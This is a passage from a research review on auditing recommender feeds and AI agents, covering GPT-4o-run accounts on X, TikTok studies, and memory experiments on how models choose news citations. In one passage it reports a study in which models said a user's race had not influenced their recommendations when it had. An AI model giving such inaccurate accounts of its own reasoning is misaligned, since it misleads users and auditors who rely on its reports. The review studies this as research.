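| From authors with many followers | 64.5% | +3.4% (−6.1 to 16.7) | −11.0% | +38.4% |
| Left-leaning | 6.5% | −6.1% (−14.6 to 2.1) | −1.4% | −17.0% |

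"Polarising" here means that a post sets social groups against each other in moral terms. The team tested a language model on 200 posts they had labelled by hand, then used it to label the posts for politics and polarisation. A separate classifier scored toxicity.

The gap in toxic content between left-leaning and right-leaning accounts is the largest in the table, but a ratio can make a small change look large. With invented figures, a rise from 2% to 3.6% is an amplification of 80%, and a rise from 8% to 9.6% is an amplification of 20%, although both add 1.6 posts per hundred. Morosini and colleagues report the shares in the Following feed for all accounts together but not for each political group, so readers can't tell from the +80.3% how many more toxic posts the left-leaning accounts saw. The groups are also narrow. Half of the left-leaning personas belong to the Outsider Left, and half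 of the right-leaning ones to the Ambivalent Right, the Pew group on the right that feels least warmly towards Donald Trump. The confidence intervals come from resampling whole personas and can be too narrow with only six on one side and eight on the other.

X amplified right-leaning content about equally for both groups. The authors think this fits a general tilt in X's feed better than personalisation, which should have given left-leaning accounts more left-leaning posts. The result for right-leaning accounts is the stronger evidence. A left-leaning account mostly follows people on its own side, so mixing in posts from the rest of X would probably increase its share of right-leaning posts even if the ranking were neutral. For a right-leaning account, the same mixing should reduce that share, yet it went up. This could still be ordinary personalisation, and the similar amplification in the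 two groups could be a coincidence. X's algorithm may also have simply promoted popular posts, and right-leaning posts may have been unusually popular in the weeks after Trump's victory.

The amplification ratio measures how far X's ranked feed departs from the Following feed, which is the closest thing on X to stated intent because users choose the accounts in it. In this experiment, however, GPT-4o chose whom to follow from X's suggested accounts, so the platform had already influenced the baseline. Right-leaning posts were more than twice as common as left-leaning ones in the Following feeds, although most of the personas leaned left. The ratio would not capture any tilt in X's suggestions, because it uses the Following feed as a neutral baseline.

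In *Auditing Political Exposure Bias*, Ye, Luceri and Ferrara (2024) ran 120 sock puppets on X in October and November 2024 and collected more than nine million posts. Their neutral accounts, which followed nobody, got a right-leaning feed by default. Their left-leaning and right-leaning accounts both saw more of the accounts on their own side, whereas the left-leaning accounts run by GPT-4o saw no amplification of left-leaning posts. Ye, Luceri and Ferrara counted posts from aligned accounts, while the GPT-4o study used a classifier to label the posts themselves, so a left-wing politician's holiday photograph would count as left-leaning only in the first study.

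Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, randomly assigned real users to one of the two feeds for about seven weeks in the summer of 2023, and 4,965 completed the study. Some participants also installed a browser extension that recorded posts from both feeds. The algorithm promoted conservative content and demoted posts by traditional media. Because the participants had established accounts and the experiment took place more than a year before the election, this agreement makes it less likely that the rightward tilt on X comes only from GPT-4o's behavior or from the news in November 2024. The study does not provide similar support for the +80.3% figure for toxic content.

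### Changing the age, gender or location

For the profile experiment, Morosini and colleagues subtracted each account's daily share of toxic posts in the Following feed from its share in the For You feed and called the result the "algorithmic lift". They used a difference instead of a ratio because on many days an account's Following feed contained no toxic posts, which would have made the ratio undefined. The logs contain 243,259 decisions over 9,733 account-days, or about 25 posts per account per day across both feeds.

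They first pooled the personas and estimated the average effect of appearing older, more urban or male. Testing these three changes on six outcomes gave 18 tests, two of which were significant at the 5% level. Appearing older raised the lift for toxic content by 0.80 points, and appearing to be in a more urban state reduced the lift for polarising content by 1.60 points. Chance alone would produce about one false positive in 18 such tests, and neither result remained significant after correction for multiple testing. Gender had no significant effect on any outcome, but X could infer gender only from the account's name, and outsiders can't check whether it tries to.

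An average near zero can hide effects that point in opposite directions. If a man's name raises the share of left-leaning posts by three points for one persona and lowers it by three for another, the two effects average to zero. The team therefore estimated a separate effect for each persona and each change, which gave 42 coefficients per outcome, and tested them jointly. For each of the six outcomes, they rejected the hypothesis that all 42 coefficients were zero. Since the average effects were close to zero, the team concluded that X's response to a profile depends on the kind of user.

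That conclusion is plausible but much less secure than the results for the two feeds. Of the 252 coefficients, 26 were significant at the 5% level, where chance would produce about 13. The authors call this analysis exploratory and advise against interpreting single coefficients. Each coefficient also compares two small groups of accounts, and joint tests of many such coefficients can reject the null hypothesis too often. Randomly shuffling the profile labels among a persona's accounts and repeating the test many times would show how large the test statistic gets by chance.

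One persona could have served as a check on the noise. Its baseline and changed locations were both in California, and the study controlled apparent location only by state. The two groups therefore had no intended difference visible to X, which makes them duplicates in the sense used by Hannák and colleagues. A "location effect" for this persona would suggest that the effects measured for the other personas might also be noise.

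If the pattern is real, audits that average over all their accounts could miss it. An auditor might find no overall difference between men and women and declare the system fair, even though it treats young conservative women worse and older liberal women better. Checking each group separately requires many more accounts.

### Whether the model's biases cancel

GPT-4o did not behave much like a typical person on X. It opened the replies to 57.1% of posts, ignored 37.1% and liked 5.8%. It followed an author only 13 times in the experiment. It was prompted to act on at least 20% of posts but acted on 63%. The time each account spent on a post also depended on how long GPT-4o took to answer, and a platform could mistake a long delay for interest.

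Morosini and colleagues argue that their method works without faithfully imitating people, as long as the accounts of each persona share a fixed policy and behave realistically enough to trigger personalisation. They say that in the profile experiment, subtracting one group's results from another's cancels any additive bias from the model.

The word "additive" is important. Suppose that, with a real person at the keyboard, political posts would make up 10% of the feed under the baseline profile and 15% under the changed one. GPT-4o's habits might distort these figures in several ways:

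| Effect of the model's habits | Baseline profile | Changed profile | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 15% | 5 points | 1.50 |
| Adds 4 points to both | 14% | 19% | 5 points | 1.36 |
| Multiplies both by 1.2 | 12% | 18% | 6 points | 1.50 |
| Pushes both to a ceiling of 20% | 20% | 20% | 0 points | 1.00 |

The team compared profiles using a difference. The additive bias cancels in that difference, as the authors claim, but the proportional bias turns a gap of 5 points into one of 6. The team compared the two feeds using a ratio, which removes the proportional bias but is still changed by the additive one.

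There is little reason to expect the bias to be additive on a platform that learns from engagement. If GPT-4o opens too many political threads, X will probably show the account more political posts, and how many more may depend on the profile. In the worst case, the last row, an account that engages with almost everything political might receive as many political posts as X will show anyone, whatever its age or gender, which would hide a real effect of the profile. A bias towards inaction could also hide an effect. If X treats men and women differently only once they engage with sport, a persona that ignores sport will never reveal the difference.

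Random assignment lets the experiment validly measure how X treats two differently labelled accounts that both behave like GPT-4o playing this persona, but it doesn't establish that a real person would see the same difference, or even one in the same direction. For the comparison between feeds, the authors accept that GPT-4o's habits may have influenced how much amplification they measured. They could test this by running the same personas with a different language model, or with a GPT-4o prompt that reduces thread-reading, and checking whether the estimates change.

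*PersonaAct* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) instead trains agents on the recorded behaviour of real users of short-video platforms. This could bring an agent's habits closer to those of the people it represents. It also gives up part of the separation that Morosini and colleagues wanted, because the recorded behaviour already reflects what a platform showed those people.

### Feedback, new accounts and lost accounts

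Each account used both feeds, so engagement in one might have changed the other. If the two feeds had grown more alike over time, the amplification ratio would be too small. Morosini and colleagues checked for this by calculating the ratio over increasingly long periods. For right-leaning posts, it was +29.8% on an account's first day, +24.2% over the first week and +23.4% over the first two weeks. For left-leaning posts, it went from −21.7% on the first day to −6.2% over the first week. They think X needed a few days to adjust to each account and then settled.

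The first-day figures agree with Ye and colleagues' finding that a new account leans right by default. The later stability is weaker evidence because the periods overlap. Half of the accounts were active on 12 days or fewer, so the figures for the full study are based largely on the same posts as the figures for the first two weeks.

Gauthier and colleagues found a slower kind of feedback. Among participants who had previously used the chronological feed, 11.7% of those switched to the algorithmic feed followed a conservative account at the end, compared with 8.0% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. The evidence also suggests that users keep following such accounts after they switch the algorithm off. A ranked feed can therefore gradually change which accounts a user follows, and those follows later count as the user's stated intent. GPT-4o's accounts, with their 13 follows, could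 hardly show this effect, so an audit that compares their two feeds will miss part of the algorithm's long-term influence.

All the accounts were also new. A recommender with little history for an account may rely more on age and location than it would for someone who has used X for ten years. The study's profile effects may therefore be larger than those for established users, though nobody has measured this on X.

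The team's headline figure is 1,120 agents, but verification failures during sign-up left only 826, an average of about 15 for each combination of persona and profile instead of the planned 20. Platforms also lock or suspend some automated accounts, which their terms often forbid. The median account was active for 12 days, and fewer than one in ten were active for 21 days or more.

| Profile | Planned accounts | Accounts that started | Average days active |
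|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 280 | 219 | 13.2 |
| Changed location | 280 | 191 | 13.4 |
| Changed age | 280 | 209 | 13.3 |
| Changed gender | 280 | 207 | 12.8 |

Losing accounts makes the estimates less precise, but it biases them only if the surviving accounts differ between profiles. The authors found no significant difference in days active. They also argue that failures during sign-up can't cause bias, because the lost accounts were interchangeable with those that survived. This is mostly convincing, because the failures happened before the accounts had done anything. But accounts in the same group had different names, birth dates and connections. If the sign-up checks were sensitive to those details, the survivors would not be a random selection.

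Their test for later losses averages over the 14 personas. If changing the apparent age shortened the life of some personas' accounts and lengthened that of others, the average would hide it, just as the pooled estimates may have hidden the effects on content. Testing each persona separately would be noisy with so few accounts, but it would match the claim they want to make.

### Learning how to steer a feed

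Morosini and colleagues kept the behaviour fixed to see what effect the profile has. *AutoLike* (Le, Elmalaki and colleagues, 2025) looks for the behaviour that leads a feed to a particular kind of content, such as sad videos about mental health. It treats this as a reinforcement learning problem, in which a program tries actions and learns from a numerical reward.

After each action, AutoLike scores the next video from 0 to 1 for how close it is to the topic and how negative it is. The reward is

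R = 1 − (distance from the target ÷ √2)

where √2 is the largest distance possible. If the target is (1, 1) and the next video scores (0.8, 0.4), the distance is about 0.63 and the reward about 0.55. The program keeps an estimate, Q, of how much reward each action will eventually bring in each situation, and updates it as

new Q = old Q + α × (R + γ × best next Q − old Q)

α sets how quickly the program learns, and γ sets how much weight it gives later rewards. If α is 0.1, γ is 0.9, the old estimate is 0.40 and the best next estimate is 0.50, the reward of 0.55 raises the estimate to 0.46. Over thousands of videos, actions that bring the feed closer to the target should end up with the highest values.

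Le and colleagues never ran the learning version on TikTok, however. At about 30 seconds per video, watching a thousand videos takes more than eight hours. The learning would need many thousands, and TikTok sometimes stopped the accounts from watching more. The accounts instead followed a fixed rule, liking a video if a classifier was more than 50% confident that it matched the target (60% when the target combined a topic with sadness) and skipping it otherwise. In this report's terms, these were scripted accounts that used a machine-learning classifier.

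After about 100 videos, the account that liked pets had received roughly three times as many matching videos as a control account that only scrolled, and the sports account twice as many. Both kept receiving them at the same rate while they skipped the next 50 videos. An account looking for sad videos on any subject received no more of them than the control. The account that looked for sad videos about mental health had received twice as many as the control by the 125th video, and three times as many by the end. Le and colleagues suggest that TikTok personalises by topic more than by mood. But they ran only one account for each target and compared them all with the same control. The lack of an effect for sadness may be due to chance, or the classifier may judge mood poorly.

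A working version of AutoLike would be useful to a regulator who wants to know how easily a child's account could reach harmful videos. It would be unsuitable for comparing profiles while it is still learning, because two accounts with different feeds would learn different policies. The auditor could let it learn on one account, freeze the learned policy, and then run that policy under several profiles.

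Other recent TikTok audits combine an LLM's judgement of each video with scripted actions. In *The DSA's Blind Spot* (2026), a study of advertising and the profiling of minors, GPT-4.1 judges whether each video matches the account's assigned interest, and a fixed routine then watches, likes and bookmarks it. *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok* (2026) uses a similar routine but also gives the model the user's stance and a transcript of the speech. This design is less realistic than letting the model choose freely, but its decisions are easier to check. An auditor can count how often the model misjudges a video's topic, whereas there is no correct answer to whether a young woman in Tennessee would have opened a thread.

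### Copying an account's history

In *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026) introduce a way to compare how different actions would affect the same TikTok account, which none of the designs above allows. They "clone" the account by reproducing its viewing history in new accounts, which they found TikTok treated indistinguishably. They then vary what the user does next, whereas Morosini and colleagues vary the user's profile under a fixed policy.

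The researchers ran the experiment five times each for cooking, fitness and sports betting. In each run, one account first showed an interest in the topic over 200 videos. Two of its clones then skipped every video, while another two watched the videos on the topic and pressed "Not Interested" after each one. The second pair gave conflicting signals by watching the videos they rejected, a conflict that was missing from Liu and colleagues' YouTube audit.

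Both kinds of behaviour reduced the topic's share of the feed, and pressing the button was usually more effective than skipping. In most cases, the stated wish outweighed the watching that came just before it. But when one clone of each pair went back to watching the topic without pressing anything, many of the feeds filled up with it again. This happened more with cooking and fitness than with sports betting. Resuming watching arguably reflects a change of mind, so the return of the videos isn't necessarily a fault. But when someone is trying to give up an interest, the algorithm could distinguish a single lapse from a real change of mind only if the stated preference persisted.

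### What would have to change for a chatbot

The policy-conditional comparison could be used on a chatbot such as ChatGPT, but the simulated user would have to write messages instead of choosing among four buttons. On X, GPT-4o could like a post without revealing the persona's age. In a conversation, its wording might suggest that the user is young, a woman or from Tennessee. If the wording suggests a young user but the account's profile says the user is 70, the auditor can't tell which signal the chatbot followed. The simplest remedy is to send the same neutrally worded script from every account, but then the simulated user can't respond to the chatbot's answers. Alternatively, the model could write the follow-up messages under instructions to leave out personal details, and the auditor could check whether readers can guess the persona from the messages alone.

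The profile would also need a different route into the system, such as the chatbot's memory or standing instructions.

A chatbot has no Following feed to serve as a baseline, but an auditor could use a chat without memory instead and calculate an amplification ratio for, say, the share of recommended restaurants that serve steak. This would measure the effect of memory but, like the ratio on X, would miss any slant present on both sides of the comparison.

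If the same model simulates the user and answers the user's questions, the two may have similar tendencies, and the simulated user may accept answers that a person would question. Using models from different companies for the two roles would reduce this risk.

Feedback is harder to handle with a conversational agent than on X, because the replicas' memories start to diverge with the first answer. The auditor could stop every conversation at a fixed point, send the same final request to each replica, and average the results over many replicas. Giving each replica a copy of the same history, as on TikTok, would be better, but this requires an agent whose memory the auditor can write.

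## Controlled experiments on an agent the auditor runs

An auditor who wants to control what is in an agent's memory can run the agent themselves. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic sell access to their models through APIs, and anyone can connect such a model to an open-source harness. The simulated user then consists of a question and whatever the auditor puts in memory, rather than an account posing as a customer. The auditor can change the question or the memory while keeping the rest of the system fixed.

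*From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (Hagar, 2026) presents TRACE (Transparent Research on Agent Contexts and Environments), a software package for controlled experiments on AI agents. Hagar used it to test whether an agent's memory of a user changes which sources the agent cites about the 2026 US midterm elections.

### Changing one component at a time

TRACE runs on Pi, an open-source harness with short default instructions and four basic tools for reading, writing and editing files and running commands. The researcher writes a baseline configuration that fixes the model, instructions, tools and memory. The researcher then lists conditions that each replace one part of the baseline. Pi normally loads any instruction files it finds on the computer, but TRACE turns this off so that the researcher's own settings don't affect the experiment.

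The researcher can vary four stages of memory separately. The examples below are for a user who asks for a restaurant:

| Stage | What the researcher sets | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Contents | The stored records | The user is vegan; the user has a dog |
| Retrieval | Which records the harness selects for this request | Only the record about diet |
| Representation | How the records become text | A sentence, a list or a short profile |
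| Delivery | How the text reaches the model | In the standing instructions, in a hidden message before the question, through a memory tool or in a file |

Commercial products involve the same choices, but outsiders can't vary them one by one. If ChatGPT recommends a steakhouse to this user, an auditor can't tell whether the harness failed to retrieve the record or the model received it and disregarded it. TRACE logs the full text that the harness sends before each model call, so the researcher can check. The log doesn't show why a model chose one source over another, so the researcher has to compare conditions to find out.

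TRACE can also replace live search with a "fixture", a tool that returns results the researcher has prepared. In Hagar's experiment, the search tool returned the same ten articles for each question, whatever query the model wrote. Any effect of memory therefore had to come from how the model chose among those articles or wrote its answer. Fixing the results makes the cause of an effect clearer, but it excludes the effect memory can have in a real product by changing the query and therefore the results.

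### The midterm experiment

Hagar took five questions from the LLM Election Observatory, a project that collects AI systems' answers about the election. The questions cover the election's consequences, how likely fraud is to help decide it, how voters can stay informed, recent news about the Senate candidate Abdul El-Sayed, and which party will win the Senate.

Hagar assembled ten articles for each question. Nine were ordinary articles, three each from left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning publishers, as rated by AllSides, an organisation that rates media bias. The tenth made a false or unsupported claim, for example that fabricated postal ballots had changed Senate results in Nevada. Of the 45 ordinary articles, 40 came from citations that the Observatory collected in September 2026, so they resemble what real systems retrieve. The model saw each article's title, web address and first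 40 words, and could open the full page.

There were ten memory conditions, including a control with no memory. Two memories identified the user as a Republican or a Democrat. Two gave the user's occupation as college professor or real estate broker, because these are among the most Democratic and most Republican occupations in the United States, respectively. Three named a publisher the user likes to read, one each from the left, centre and right of that question's articles. One described a user who distrusts the mainstream media and is developing a theory about the integrity of the midterms, and the last was a placebo about a houseplant on the user's desk. The harness inserted each memory in a hidden message just before the question, without instructions on how to use it.

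Hagar tested three OpenAI models (GPT-6 Luna, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra) and three Anthropic models (Claude Sonnet 5.5, Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1). The 3,000 trials covered six models, ten conditions and five questions, with ten repetitions of each combination. In each repetition, Hagar shuffled a question's articles and then used that order for every model and memory. Each answer with a memory can therefore be compared with an answer without one from the same model, to the same question, with the articles in the same order.

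Hagar used these pairs in a randomisation test to judge whether a difference could be due to chance. If memory has no effect, the labels "memory" and "no memory" within a pair are interchangeable, so the test swaps them at random 100,000 times and counts how often the shuffled data give an average difference at least as large as the real one. Hagar then corrected the seven main results for multiple testing.

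### How the balance score works

For partisan balance, Hagar looked at the first three articles an answer cites and computed

Balance = (right-leaning articles − left-leaning articles) ÷ articles counted

The score runs from −1 (all left-leaning) to +1 (all right-leaning). Suppose a model without a memory answers the Senate question and cites Mediaite and another site, which both count as left-leaning, and Reuters, which counts as centrist. The score is (0 − 2)/3, or −0.67. With the Republican memory, it cites Fox News, Reuters and Mediaite, and the score is (1 − 1)/3, or 0. Replacing one left-leaning source with a right-leaning one has moved the score 0.67 to the right. An average shift of 0.125 equals one such replacement in about every five answers.

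The table shows the average changes across the six models, compared with no memory.

| Memory | Outcome | Change | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likes a left-leaning publisher | That publisher in the first three citations | +33.0 points | 28.7 to 37.7 |
| Likes a centrist publisher | Same | +32.7 points | 28.0 to 37.3 |
| Likes a right-leaning publisher | Same | +39.0 points | 34.3 to 43.7 |
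| Republican | Balance | +0.125 | 0.081 to 0.166 |
| Democrat | Balance | −0.035 | −0.072 to 0.002 |
| College professor | Balance | −0.04 | −0.074 to −0.001 |
| Real estate broker | Balance | −0.03 | −0.07 to 0.01 |
| Distrusts the media | Balance | +0.123 | 0.085 to 0.161 |
| Distrusts the media | Misinformation article cited anywhere | +6.3 points | 2.7 to 10.0 |
| Houseplant | Balance | +0.013 | −0.025 to 0.051 |
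| Houseplant | Misinformation article cited anywhere | 0.0 points | −3.0 to 3.0 |

A memory that the user liked a particular publisher had by far the clearest effect. The effect differed between the two companies' models because they cite different numbers of sources. The Claude models cited 6.4 to 7.3 of the ten articles on average even without a memory, so the preferred publisher mostly moved up the list. The OpenAI models cited only about three, so the memory often added a publisher they would otherwise have left out. For GPT-6 Luna, the memory raised the share of answers with the preferred right-leaning publisher in the first three citations from 8% to 58%.

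The intervals show how much the results would vary if someone repeated the experiment with the same five questions. They don't account for the choice of questions, so they understate the uncertainty. When Hagar left out one question at a time, the effect of liking a left-leaning publisher ranged from 24.6 to 38.8 points.

### Why the Democrat memory did less

Without memory, all six models already leaned left on average in their first three citations, from −0.10 for Fable 5.1 to −0.36 for GPT-6.1 Sol. Hagar suggests that this gave them less room to move further left. A left-leaning baseline can matter even though none of the averages is near the limit of −1, because a model can replace only the right-leaning sources it would otherwise have cited.

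In an example with invented numbers, 45% of a model's first three citations lean left, 20% lean right and the rest are centrist. The balance, which is the right-leaning share minus the left-leaning share, is −0.25. A Republican memory makes the model replace one in seven of its left-leaning sources with right-leaning ones, which raises the balance by 2 × 0.45/7, or about 0.13. A Democrat memory of equal strength makes it replace one in seven of its right-leaning sources with left-leaning ones, which lowers the balance by only 2 × 0.20/7, or about 0.06. This is close to the pattern Hagar found, and −0.06 lies within the interval for the Democrat memory, so the models could be equally responsive to both parties.

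The results for GPT-6.1 Sol fit this explanation. It had the strongest leftward lean, moved 0.243 to the right with the Republican memory and did not move with the Democrat one. But there are only 50 pairs for each model and memory, and when Hagar tested the models separately, the Republican effect remained significant for only two, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra.

Studies of the opinions models express give mixed support. *Assessing Attack Surfaces in Generative Search Engines through Publisher Attributes* (2026) summarises an earlier study in which models shifted strongly for conservative users and only slightly for progressive ones. In *Framing the Narrative*, Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) gave ten models short user biographies before asking them survey questions on ten contentious topics. A liberal identity moved answers in the liberal direction for every model with enough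 data, and a conservative identity moved every model's answers in the conservative direction. A model can apparently adapt its opinion to a Democrat without changing its sources much.

In the same study, a stated ideology affected answers much more than race, gender, age or education did. This agrees with Hagar's failure to detect an effect of occupation. The professor result is borderline because its interval just excludes zero, but the randomisation test gives p = 0.07. The broker memory should have moved citations to the right, but any shift was slightly to the left. The models either didn't infer a party from the job or didn't act on the inference.

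### Media distrust and misinformation

The average increase of 6.3 points in citations of misinformation describes none of the six models well:

| Model | No memory | Media-distrust memory |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 24% | 54% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 6% | 20% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 26% | 20% |
| The three OpenAI models | 0% | 0% |

Only the increase for Opus was significant on its own. The average across the other five models was 1.6 points. Hagar also analysed the data with a hierarchical logistic model, which is better suited to yes-or-no outcomes, and the estimate for all six models fell to 0.6 points, with an interval from −3.5 to 4.6. So there is good evidence that this memory affected Opus 5.5, but little evidence of a general effect on AI agents.

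The OpenAI models never cited the misinformation article in 1,500 trials, although picking three of the ten articles at random would have included it in about 30% of their answers. Citing fewer sources therefore doesn't fully explain their record. Opus also cited the article less often than random selection would have, even with the distrust memory. The count includes answers that cited the article to criticise it, and nearly all of the increase came after the third citation. Readers of those answers were more likely to come across the article, but they may also have seen a rebuttal.

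The distrust memory also combines two cues, a dislike of mainstream media and an interest in a theory about election integrity. An agent might cite a conspiracy article because the memory suggests the user would reject other sources, or because the article concerns the theory the user is working on. *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (Fu, Meng and colleagues, 2026) separated two cues by giving 13 models a user's political identity, a stated opinion, both or neither, and scoring the political slant of the replies. A model's sensitivity to one cue did not predict its sensitivity to the other, and the joint effect was generally smaller than the sum of the two. Hagar's combined result therefore can't show how much each cue contributed. TRACE could test each separately, which would take 300 trials per added memory.

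### The houseplant as a control for noise

The houseplant memory measures baseline noise, as the duplicate account does in Hannák and colleagues' audit of Google Search. It also tests whether simply having a memory changes the outcomes. Averaged across the six models, the houseplant memory had no detectable effect on any outcome.

The placebo results are a reason for caution about effects on single models. Opus moved 0.133 to the right when its memory mentioned a houseplant (p = 0.018 before correction). With the media-distrust memory, it moved 0.173 to the right, which Hagar counts as significant. Across five outcomes and six models, one or two placebo results of this size are expected by chance. If noise can move Opus by 0.133, a shift of 0.173 is weak evidence that the media-distrust memory had an effect. The 30-point increase in misinformation for the same model is much harder to explain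 as noise.

The result for the Democrat memory also changes when it is compared with the houseplant placebo instead of no memory. The shift is then −0.052, with an interval from −0.087 to −0.018. This suggests a small real effect, although its existence shouldn't depend on the choice of control.

### Preferences that come from the model

A preference for certain websites can also draw an agent away from a request. Song, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Source Preference in the Wild*, gave 12 models no information about the user and studied how they chose products, hotels and academic papers from web search results. They ran each list in every rotation, so that each result appeared once in each position. They compared results from different websites that met the same requirements and appeared in the same position. Every model selected some sites more often than equally suitable alternatives.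 Ten of the 12 favoured Booking.com, for example, while half avoided Expedia.

The team next compared pairs in which one result met one requirement fewer than the other. Among pairs where the agent selected only one result, it selected the weaker one 68% of the time in the median case when that result came from a favoured site and the better one came from an avoided site. When the sites were swapped, it selected the weaker one only 2% of the time.

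That comparison can't prove that the website's name was responsible, because favoured sites might also show clearer descriptions or better reviews, which a count of requirements would miss. Song and colleagues therefore swapped the sites' names and addresses while keeping the text of each result the same. Each model then selected the same product more often when it carried the name of a favoured shop, by 19 to 65 percentage points. The effects were smaller for hotels and papers.

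Missing information explains part of this. When a user asked for a low price and the listings gave none, models sometimes justified their choice by saying that the favoured shop was usually cheap. Adding the same suitable price to both listings made all five models tested choose the favoured shop less often, by 3 to 28 points.

When an agent recommends something that doesn't fit the request, the user's history may not be the cause. To find out, an auditor needs a condition without memory. Holding the search results constant isn't enough, because the names and order of the sources can also affect the choice. Hagar's matched pairs keep the source names and order the same with and without memory.

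### An earlier study of race and recommendations

In *Stereotype or Personalization?* (2024), Kantharuban, Milbauer and colleagues put information about the user into the request itself. This earlier study used models that companies have since replaced, but it includes a test that Hagar's experiment lacks. The team asked seven models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google to recommend American universities, or neighbourhoods in New York, Los Angeles or Chicago. Some of the roughly 120,000 requests stated the user's race, for example with "keep in mind, I am Black". Others hinted at it through dialect or by mentioning something associated with a racial group, such as volunteering for a particular organisation.

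The team then used government statistics to calculate the average share of the user's own group in the recommended places. If a model recommends three neighbourhoods that are 10%, 20% and 30% Black, the score for a Black user is 20%. Stating the user's race raised this score substantially for Black, Hispanic and Asian users. Mentioning an organisation or activity associated with a race had a smaller but consistent effect, and using a dialect had little or no effect.

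White users received much the same recommendations whether or not they mentioned their race, because the models' default recommendations already suited them. Hagar's Democrat memory also had a weak effect, and in both cases the small shift may mean that the default already favours the group.

After each recommendation, the team asked the model whether the user's race had influenced it. The models often answered no when it had. GPT-4o recommended neighbourhoods that were 12.5% Black on average to users who gave no sign of their race. For Black users, the average was 15.9% when the model answered no and 35.6% when it answered yes. Auditors therefore shouldn't rely on an agent's account of what influenced it. Comparing its recommendations with and without a cue to the user's race is more reliable.

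Kantharuban and colleagues argue that models should personalise when a user writes "keep in mind, I am Black", but not when a user mentions a volunteering job. The first user is asking the model to take the information into account, while the second may not be. Hagar's memories are harder to judge by this standard, because the user didn't mention them in the request and may not know that the agent has stored them.

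### How far the results carry over to products

Hagar's design let him attribute a change in citations to a particular memory, which is difficult in an audit of a commercial chatbot. But Hagar did not test ChatGPT or the Claude app. Those products have their own instructions, search tools and memory systems, any of which could strengthen or weaken the effect. For example, a company might instruct its model to ignore political affiliation when choosing news sources.

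The memories were also unlike those that build up over months of use. Each was only one or two sentences placed right before the question, which may have led the model to treat them as relevant. In a real product, "likes to read the Washington Examiner" might be one of fifty stored facts, and the harness might not retrieve it, which could make the effect smaller. But a long record of conservative reading, voting and donations could affect citations more than a sentence or two does.

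*How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* (Feng, Gan and colleagues, 2026) gives some reason to think that a longer memory causes more mistakes. In its test, four models judged whether each of several remembered preferences applied to a request. They judged every preference correctly in only 2% to 6% of cases, compared with 73% for people. The models were older, the newest being GPT-5, and the preferences were invented. TRACE could test whether a longer memory also causes mistakes in citations by hiding one of Hagar's memories among many irrelevant ones, or by moving it to a file that the model has to open.

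### When a remembered preference serves the request

Feng and colleagues sort remembered preferences by what the agent should do with them. It should ignore some, use some to add suggestions to a general answer, and let some determine the whole answer. A liking for music with a strong rhythm is useful when someone wants a running playlist, but the agent should ignore it when they ask for something to help them sleep. People were right about which preferences to ignore 86% of the time, while the models were right between 6% and 38% of the time. *PersonaMem-v3* (2026) adds that even a relevant memory can be socially inappropriate to use, as when a hotel recommendation mentions the user's interest in facial surgery.

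By this standard, Hagar's publisher effect is reasonable for some questions and doubtful for others. Someone who asks how to stay informed about the election probably wants sources they will read, so putting a favourite publisher first helps. Someone who asks which party will win the Senate wants an accurate forecast. Citing the favourite publisher does no harm if it has a good article on the polls, but if memory leads the model to cite it instead of better evidence, the answer serves the request less well. Hagar measured which sources the models cited, not whether the answers got better or worse, so the 33 to 39 points include both cases.

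People often don't prefer answers that use their personal memories. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), 87 participants compared pairs of answers to questions they had previously asked ChatGPT, one written with their memories and one without. When the model had ordinary instructions, they preferred the answer with memory in 38.7% of comparisons and the one without in 41.9%. When the model was told to use personal context wherever possible, the figures were 34.6% and 49.3%. The researchers had selected questions for which memory changed the answer substantially, so the results don't describe everyday use. When ten participants repeated some comparisons three days later, their choices agreed with their earlier ones only 68% of the time.

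Using a language model instead of people to make these judgements can overstate how welcome personalisation is. In the same study, GPT-5.2 chose the answer with memory in 67.2% of the comparisons where participants had a clear preference, while the participants chose it in 45.0%.

An experiment on citations could test for displacement more directly by borrowing Song and colleagues' comparison of better and worse results. The auditor would give the favourite publisher an article that answers only part of the question, and another publisher one that answers all of it. If the model cites the weaker article first only when it has the memory, the memory has displaced better evidence.

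None of Hagar's memories contrasts what a user asked for with what the user clicked on, since "The user likes to read Fox News" doesn't record where the preference came from. An auditor could replace that memory with two versions, one recording that the user asked for Fox News and the other that the user often opens its articles. Every simulated user would then request nonpartisan sources, and that request should override either memory. If it doesn't, comparing the two versions would show whether the agent gives past clicks as much weight as past instructions.

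## Audits of deployed chatbots and AI search tools

Hagar could control the agent's memory because he ran the agent himself. To find out how a commercial chatbot treats different users, an auditor has to question it as the company released it. The auditor can do this through the public website or app, or through the API, which usually gives access to a similar model without the product's own instructions, memory and safety filters. Auditors can ask far more questions through the API, but the answers they get from the website or app are closer to what people actually see.

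### The 2024 election, day by day

*Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models* (Cen, Ilyas and colleagues, 2025) put a fixed survey to 12 models almost every day from 23 July to 12 November 2024. The survey had 573 questions in 22 versions each, or 12,606 prompts, plus 32 benchmark questions unrelated to the US election. Fortune (2025) reported a total of 16 million responses. The team sent each question separately through APIs, so the models had no earlier conversation or user history to draw on. Eight models had no web access. A Perplexity model searched the web itself, and the team built three more search agents by connecting models to Google. Companies have since replaced all these models, so the study mainly records how models answered in 2024.

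Some questions, such as how the election process works, should have had stable answers. Others could change with the news, such as which candidate voters trusted on the economy. To measure change, the team turned each answer into an embedding, a list of 384 numbers that represents its meaning. They then compared each day's embedding, u, with the average embedding for the same prompt over the whole study, v:

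Distance = 1 − (u · v) ÷ (|u| × |v|)

A distance of 0 means the two point in the same direction, and 1 means they have nothing in common.

Responses from models without web access changed abruptly around 3 September, 24 September and 2 October, and the changes lasted. The October shift appeared only in GPT-4o and coincided with OpenAI's release of a new version through the API. Cen and colleagues could not explain the other two. The 3 September shift affected several Claude and GPT models at once, although the team had requested fixed versions of Claude 3 Haiku and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The team also switched to a new Perplexity model on that date, so a change in its own software may have caused the shift.

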